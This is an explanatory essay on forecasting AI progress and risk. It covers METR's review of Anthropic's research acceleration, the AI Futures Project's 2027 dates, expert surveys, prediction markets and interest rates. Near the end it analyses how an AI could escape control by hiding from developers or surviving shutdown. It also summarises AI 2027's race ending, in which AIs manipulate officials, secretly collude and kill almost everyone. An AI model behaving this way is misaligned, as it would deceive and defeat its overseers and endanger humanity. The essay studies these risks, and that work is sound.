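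The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to a METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its method, for instance by changing how it estimated the difficulty of test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this was because either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the rate was about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

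Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public scores also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Scores from unreleased models rule out that explanation, but the company under study produced those scores using its own index.

METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet contributing very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration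 over the next year.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not have shown whether the figure was right.

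There were other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. None of this suggests that METR wanted a high number. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and much of METR's staff had not expected a large one.

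AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but headlines left out some of the detail. METR's estimate covers scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well those scores reflect wider ability.

The finding also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which promises extra precautions if progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's figures that it already had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought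 those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From 1.9 to 1.7, and on to the researchers

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that AI had caused. A rate of 1.9 is an extra 0.9 on top of the old pace, and 80% of that gives

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72,

or about 1.7. Dividing up the acceleration by multiplication instead of addition hardly changes it, since 1.9^0.8 is 1.67. The inputs matter more. With METR's estimate for all developers, the result is about 1.3, and with 1.9 but only half the acceleration due to AI, it is 1.45. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, without any allowance for error in the 80%.

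Speeding up all progress even this much would require speeding up researchers far more. Cotra worked out what a doubling would take. Effective compute grows through better software and bigger training runs, and AI has so far sped up only the software. To double the total, software has to improve three times as fast if it contributes half of normal progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributes two-thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

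Better software in turn needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on trend, the labor speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra guessed that the uplift needed by now was about 10x, though a much higher or lower figure would also be plausible.

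That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported informally in October. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as giving each researcher ten days for every day in the outside world, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues. The match between the two numbers is weak evidence, because one comes from a chain of rough assumptions and the other from a poll of people who volunteered an answer.

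### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

METR's figure of a 1.7-times speed-up is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, none of the forecasters had expected a speed-up this large so soon. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues therefore rebuilt their forecast using several simple extrapolations and an adjusted version of the full model.

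| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
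| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can feed an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives either July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The fourth gives December 2027 if the self-reported uplift is accurate, and July if AI was almost no use a year ago and all the speed-up has come since.

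The straight-line method, the simplest, assumes that progress continues at the faster pace of the past year without accelerating further, and it still puts the milestone in 2027. A reader who doubts the feedback loop could therefore accept this date. But the date depends on how far AI's research taste is from the best humans' today, and nobody has a good test for measuring that gap.

The last method is harder to trust. The forecasters ran many simulations with different inputs, kept those that showed a 1.7x speed-up in November, and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in them. This is sensible if the model is right, but the probability of that speed-up under the model was less than 4%, so the model may well be wrong. In that case, filtering selects the runs with the most extreme inputs. The forecasters looked for their mistake but could not settle on one. When they also required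 a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up then had to grow more slowly.

Based on these results and their own judgment, all of the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Several methods point to 2027, but they share most of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The full model uses METR's 80% guess, the uplift method uses Anthropic's surveys, and the automation method uses Anthropic's account of its own work. If Anthropic's view of itself is too flattering, most of the dates in the table are too early for the same reason.

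### Were more chips responsible?

Training compute did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in this experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no other change.

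Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, later put AI's share of the acceleration below half. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labor and the company multiplies its experimental compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which reduces the speed-up due to AI's labor from about 1.7 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about 1.4.

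This is a strong objection to the 80%, but Tadepalli is reasoning from what Anthropic should have done. METR saw internal compute figures and still guessed 80%, and because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how it treated experimental compute. One could also reply that if AI was the reason for buying the chips, AI caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction still matters to a forecaster because a better AI can be copied at once, while a company that relies on extra experimental compute has to keep finding chips and can't raise its share of them forever.

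### Can staff really be working 12 times as fast?

The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a 7x speed-up of labor would be enough to produce roughly METR's result, but then judged this speed-up implausible because of what it implies about staffing.

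The calculation depends on how much a larger team helps. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast is worth 7², or 49, times as many people. Anthropic would then rather keep one researcher in 49, and lose 98% of them, than give up its AI. Using the exponents in Greenblatt's model, a 7x speed-up is also worth

7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8

times as much experimental compute, so Anthropic would rather lose 91% of that. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree to either trade.

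OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. With the same assumptions, those answers imply that the latest AI makes labor

1/√0.6 ≈ 1.29 or 1/0.7^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34

times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a labor speed-up of this size would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

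However, the 1.3x is the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful to programmers, while Anthropic's staff may have been comparing with working without AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup over no AI would be almost 2x, still well short of 7x. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies, though not by much.

Tadepalli's experience suggests how honest people could overstate how much AI speeds up their work. Writing a review of METR's report took Tadepalli eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But that was a short stretch of work that suited AI, and someone who remembers such stretches may report 5x for everything. People might also balk at calling themselves 1,100% more productive, which is equivalent to a 12x speed-up.

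If uplift is as low as Tadepalli thinks, something else must explain the rise in Anthropic's scores. Experimental compute could be part of it, as could training methods that happened to work well or an index that exaggerates the change. If the cause was chance or a temporary rise in spending, there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

### Google DeepMind catches up

If better internal AI greatly speeds up research, a company with weaker internal AI should keep falling further behind. In mid-2026, many people thought Google DeepMind was in that position. By November its Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon were scoring well on benchmarks, and Tadepalli takes the recovery as evidence that AI uplift isn't yet decisive. DeepMind's own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

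The evidence is indirect, because companies' released models can be close in capability while their unreleased ones are far apart, and Tadepalli accepts that some internal gap probably remains. A company with more chips or a better training idea could also catch up for a while even if AI were greatly speeding up research at every company. The recovery is stronger evidence against the fear that one company's lead will become permanent than against a general acceleration across the industry.

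### Faster automation or an explosion?

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from Anthropic's acceleration. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and the second is that once this happens, progress will keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second.

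The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first of these effects turned out to be much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in AI ability brought a large rise in useful labor.

Chips could become the limit at the second link. Some economists hold that if labor grows quickly and computing power doesn't, computing power alone sets the pace. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without a matching rise in compute rules out the strictest version of this view. Tadepalli's point about experimental compute weakens that argument, since compute for experiments may have risen. Even if Davidson is right, chips could become the limit when progress reaches five or ten times the old pace. Some improvements to algorithms might also appear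 only when companies train larger models, however much research labor is available.

Davidson raised his estimate of the third link slightly because some recent progress, as with reinforcement learning, came from improvements that were easier to find than before. He also notes that doubting one link can strengthen another. If AI's labor didn't drive the faster progress, then a given amount of research effort must have produced more than expected, which supports the third link.

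Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "still could go either way" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. But he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that, and he thinks people could not handle even that pace.

Tadepalli makes a related objection to the forecast for TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at almost everything as one more research problem, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect AGI late usually reject that step, because they think AI will need data from fields such as medicine or management, where results come slowly and are hard to score. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. If a forecaster thinks there is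 an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that it would then lead to TED-AI within the same year, their forecast for TED-AI should be 20%.

### Which assumptions move the date most

Most of the argument has been about how much of the acceleration AI caused, but other inputs can matter more. The next table shows the months until a milestone arrives under a simple model, which adds AI's contribution to the old pace of progress and assumes that anything else that sped up progress in 2026 is temporary. The first pace is the AI Futures Project's 1.7x, and the second is the 1.4x that follows if chips explain much of the acceleration.

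| Pace today and distance at the old pace | AI's contribution stays constant | It doubles every year | It doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x, 2.5 years away | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 1.4x, 2.5 years away | 21 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 1.7x, 10 years away | 71 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| 1.4x, 10 years away | 86 months | 43 months | 29 months |

Accepting Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share delays the forecast date of a nearby milestone by only three or four months. Changing the assumed distance to the milestone from 2.5 to 10 years has a much larger effect, adding between one year and more than five. Nobody has measured this distance, so forecasters infer it from their judgment of how good AI's research taste is now and how good it needs to be. Two people who agree on every figure in METR's report can still disagree about the distance by a factor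 of four.

The forecast also depends on how fast AI's contribution grows, especially if the milestone is far away. If the milestone would take ten years to reach without AI, and AI currently makes research 1.7 times as fast, it is almost six years away if AI's contribution stays constant and two years away if that contribution doubles every six months. The best evidence for rapid growth is the trend in staff surveys, which may be more reliable than any single survey if employees exaggerate by about the same amount each time. But if their enthusiasm grows as the models improve, the surveys will overstate the growth as well as the contribution itself.

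Forecasts of superintelligence also depend on the third link in Davidson's loop and on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. METR could not test either in its eleven weeks at one company, because AI has not yet automated AI research.

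## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgment of a few people who talk to one another. A forecaster can also ask hundreds of people, or look at how investors use their money. Averaging many guesses cancels mistakes in different directions, but not mistakes the whole group shares.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They had to judge when this would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and assume no major disruption to science. Their combined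 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The later one covered more venues, but researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year shift. Forecasts have also moved later. When another team went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, the group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Answers that can shift by more than a decade within a few years are not reliable enough to identify the right decade.

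Another 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet this date is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation group first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have made them more cautious. If so, the task group might also have given a later date after thinking about the hardest tasks.

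The form of the question affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. Half of the respondents supplied years for given probabilities, such as 50%, and the other half supplied probabilities for given years. The first group's 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the task and occupation answers, took medians instead of means, and got 2073. Averaging two contradictory answers can't show which is right. But Adamczewski also recommends quoting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, though it still doesn't show how much individuals disagree. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

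Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance, and it found no sign that the people who declined would have changed the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most had little practice with the question, and probably few were campaigners.

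A different group can give a very different answer to almost the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that defined HLMI almost identically. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. AI progress after 2023 could explain part of the 17-year difference from 2047, but people who already expect HLMI soon are more likely to take part in such a survey.

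AI Impacts ran a newer survey in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that its results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but the AI Impacts blog still didn't list them in January 2026. Sarma and colleagues also treated 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey. The opinions behind that figure are now three years old.

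### What researchers say about extinction

The 2023 survey is also the source of the common claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. The 5% is the median answer to a question about future AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people could survive. The question also had no deadline, so the answer isn't a dated forecast and isn't directly comparable with Hinton's 10% to 20% within 30 years. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

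A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome occurring because humans were unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so these answers should have been lower. Instead, 51% of this group gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question. The difference is small, but it suggests that many respondents were reacting to the description rather than working out a probability.

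An earlier forecast date for AI doesn't always come with greater fear of harm. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a survey that put a version of the first extinction question, with the word "unimpeded" added, to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so their answers are very weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

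### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions, mostly about world politics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, according to an account Hadshar co-wrote. The participants had incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate.

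In a forecasting tournament reported by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. Months of debate changed few participants' minds and did little to close gaps like this one.

One explanation is that the two groups' main disagreement wasn't about technical facts. Fisher and Severini argue that opinions on AI's future depend largely on beliefs about history and how technology changes. They cite Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". A better understanding of neural networks wouldn't settle that kind of disagreement.

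There are reasons to distrust both groups. People who become experts on AI risk often do so because they already think the risk is high. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where it is usually right to expect little change, and that habit may mislead them about a technology that improves tenfold in a year. Their track records don't clearly show which group is more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's questions that resolved by mid-2025. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more than experts have.

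The wording of a question can matter far more than who answers it. Karger and colleagues also asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI, and the estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. An eightfold gap between two groups looks small next to that difference, though experts are probably less easily swayed by wording.

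### A panel that answers again and again

FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, since June 2025. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the results is more likely to mean that panelists have changed their minds.

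In April and May 2026 the panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive, using the definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The corresponding figures for superforecasters were 80% and 2047.

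People who quote the 2050 date often leave out that it assumes AGI will come before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

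The panelists were also forecasting one another's judgments. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks most colleagues won't agree it has arrived until 2035 should answer 2035. FRI uses questions like this so that it can score the answers, but they are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, panelists had in fact estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist who was certain that rapid progress would not happen, but that 23% of the panel would choose it anyway, would answer 23%. FRI corrected the wording but maintains that its main findings stand.

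The panel is more useful than most sources for forecasting harm because some of its questions are directly about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panelists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

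| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and treats all other cases as slow progress, gets an overall chance of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100.

The superforecasters thought smaller harms were more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely as not to come by 2035, which makes the overall chance by then about 31%. FRI calls this a "major" harm event, but an accident that killed 50 people would be far smaller than the harm most dated warnings describe.

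Another question shows how a strict rule can exclude the kind of event people have in mind. The experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

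### Question sites

Anyone can make a forecast on sites such as Metaculus and update it at any time. On July 26, 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 3, 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 8, 2030 for the first "general" AI.

Neither definition is close to what most people mean by AGI. For the weak version, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of the SAT, and explore the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the stronger version, it has to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a model car. An AI could do all of this without being able to do most jobs, and one that could do most jobs could still fall short of the stronger definition because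 nobody had connected it to a suitable robot.

The weak question's history shows how much such details can matter. Its median was 2026 in a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). By June 20, 2026, the median had moved later, to June 2028, even though AI had improved quickly. The most likely reason is that forecasters began to doubt that anyone would run the required tests on one system and announce the result. Five weeks later, the median had moved more than nine months earlier.

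Such sites have a good record on ordinary questions. A study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts on some highly consequential topics were consistently biased, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Those forecasts looked hours to years ahead. The weakly general AI question, by contrast, is scheduled to close in 2200, and a forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to work hard on the date when the points may be decades away.

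AI systems can now make forecasts too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best ones equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less traditional ones, such as conditional forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which a team of the ten best bots did almost exactly as well as ten professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best. Adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are poor, and nobody has a track record on AGI that could show which ones to drop.

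### Three dates for "AGI"

People often quote the following three forecasts as if they were rival answers to one question.

| Source | What has to exist | Who answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes four kinds of test, including one with a robot | Users of the site, July 2026 | November 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
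| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI on sale that beats top professionals at most non-physical work, for up to five times the cost | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The 20-year spread is partly due to differing definitions. Passing four kinds of test is much easier than doing every task, so it makes sense that the Metaculus date comes first.

But they can't explain why the last date is the latest. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet FRI's standard once they were on sale, so HLMI is the harder milestone and should come later. Yet FRI's experts gave the easier milestone a later date, even though they answered two and a half years after the AI researchers, when AI was far more capable. Their later date must have another cause, such as who is on the panel or the need for most of its members to agree.

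Forecasters can roughly estimate the size of each effect. Changing how AI Impacts asked the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years, and asking a more enthusiastic group moved it by about as much. Removing the condition from FRI's date adds about seven years. These effects are as large as most of the gaps in the table, so the three dates could reflect either fairly similar or very different beliefs about the technology.

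A forecast that gives a date without defining the event can't go in the table. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, so in 2027 he will have to decide what this one meant.

### What interest rates can show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behavior might be a better guide than their survey answers. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, whether they expected it to make people rich or kill them.

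People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, and would rather borrow and spend now. People who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. In both cases lenders are scarce and borrowers plentiful, so interest rates rise. A standard approximation for the rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θg + h,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

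Share prices are harder to read. Explosive growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today.

The argument is strong against anyone who thinks markets are confident of imminent upheaval, but much weaker against moderate probabilities. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that a bond's payout hardly matters to them. The payout is still worth having in the other 80% of cases, so the price of a 30-year bond should fall by at most about 20%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yearly rate by only

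−ln(0.8) / 30 ≈ 0.0074,

or about 0.7 percentage points. Changes in inflation risk or government borrowing could easily hide a difference of that size.

Short-term rates are more informative. If investors saw a 10% chance of AI making money worthless within a year, they would want about 10.5 percentage points more interest on a one-year loan. US rates are far below that, so bond investors evidently don't share Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover, unless they think their bonds would still pay out afterward.

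Investors could be wrong, however, and it is hard for someone who knows better to correct the market. A trader who expects extinction in 2040 can bet that interest rates will rise, but will profit only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. The trader could instead borrow heavily and spend now, but few lenders will lend one person enough to move the market.

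The link between growth and interest rates also assumes that the people who hold bonds will share in the growth. If AI makes its owners rich while most workers fear for their jobs, those workers may save more, which pushes rates down. Rates could then be low even though many people expect mass unemployment. A rise in rates wouldn't prove that investors expect upheaval either, because AI companies borrowing heavily to build data centers would push rates up even if every lender expected an ordinary future.

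## Getting from AI ability to large-scale harm

Measured trends and models of AI research mostly give a date for an ability, such as AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. To get a date for harm, a forecaster also has to estimate who will use the ability, who might stop them and how long the damage will take. Many forecasts leave this step out. Someone who argues that a catastrophe will happen in 2028 because superintelligence will arrive that year has assumed that harm is certain and that it follows within a year.

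How much else must happen before an AI ability leads to large-scale harm depends on the kind of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and systemic risks, which arise from how a society uses AI even if no system misbehaves. It defines a harm as catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but people can eventually recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead considered events that kill more than 10% of people. Mass unemployment could be catastrophic under the paper's definition without killing anyone.

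### Four routes to harm

To escape human control, an AI must be intelligent, pursue a goal its developers don't share, and either hide from them or survive their attempts to shut it down. To stay in power, it also needs chips, electricity and repairs, so it must control either robots or people who will do the physical work. A small escape could come well before superhuman AI, for instance if a group of AI agents kept running on a company's servers without permission. A permanent takeover probably requires AI that is better than people at strategy, unless people have already given AI control of most important systems.

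Human attackers already have a motive, and AI can give them skill. The companies with the best models restrict what the public can do with them, but some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can strip the safeguards from these "open-weight" models. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute later measured smaller gaps, but warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If the lag is six to ten months, attackers would have the hacking ability of December 2026's best models between June and October 2027. To cause large-scale harm, they would still have to reach a system whose failure hurts many people, and keep it out of service for longer than repairs normally take.

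Biological attacks require more physical steps. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid detection. Neither kind of attack requires superhuman AI, since people have carried out both without any AI.

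AI would cause mass unemployment only if employers bought it, reorganized work around it and cut jobs faster than new ones appeared. AI much like today's could cause some of these job losses, in occupations that consist mostly of tasks it does well. Unemployment across nearly the whole economy would require AI and robots that do most work more cheaply than people.

Concentration of power can happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want, so research that makes AI more obedient does nothing to prevent it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A small group whose AI could replace those people would no longer need their consent, though it would still have to overcome courts, legislatures and rivals. AI can already help a government watch its citizens, so a milder concentration of power could come early, but ruling without anyone's cooperation would take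 AI that can do nearly every job a state depends on.

### When catastrophe comes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American AI company keeps developing AI it has reason to distrust, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI makes itself so useful that officials almost always follow its advice, and December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control of their future.

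In the best-known forecast for 2027, life then seems to get better for two and a half years. The AI manages the economy well and brings cures for most diseases. It also persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both countries build huge numbers of robots and weapons. The two AIs secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

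The AI waits because in 2027 people can still switch it off and have the advantage in physical force. How long it waits depends on how fast it can build factories, and evidence about AI research has little bearing on that. By the end of 2028, the factories in the story are producing a million robots a month. A reader who accepts superintelligence in 2027 but thinks the industrial build-up would take eight years would put the end of the story in late 2035.

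*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives extraordinary abilities to only one side. If defenders had powerful AI as well, a biological catastrophe would be "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. This is a good objection as long as the defenders can trust their AI, but in the scenario's race ending they can't, because every AI capable enough to help them has joined the other side. The disagreement is therefore about whether all the most capable systems would be misaligned and would cooperate with one another.

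### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can make the missing step explicit by splitting the path to harm into events and multiplying their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier events have happened. The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

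| Event by 2070 | Probability, given the events above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
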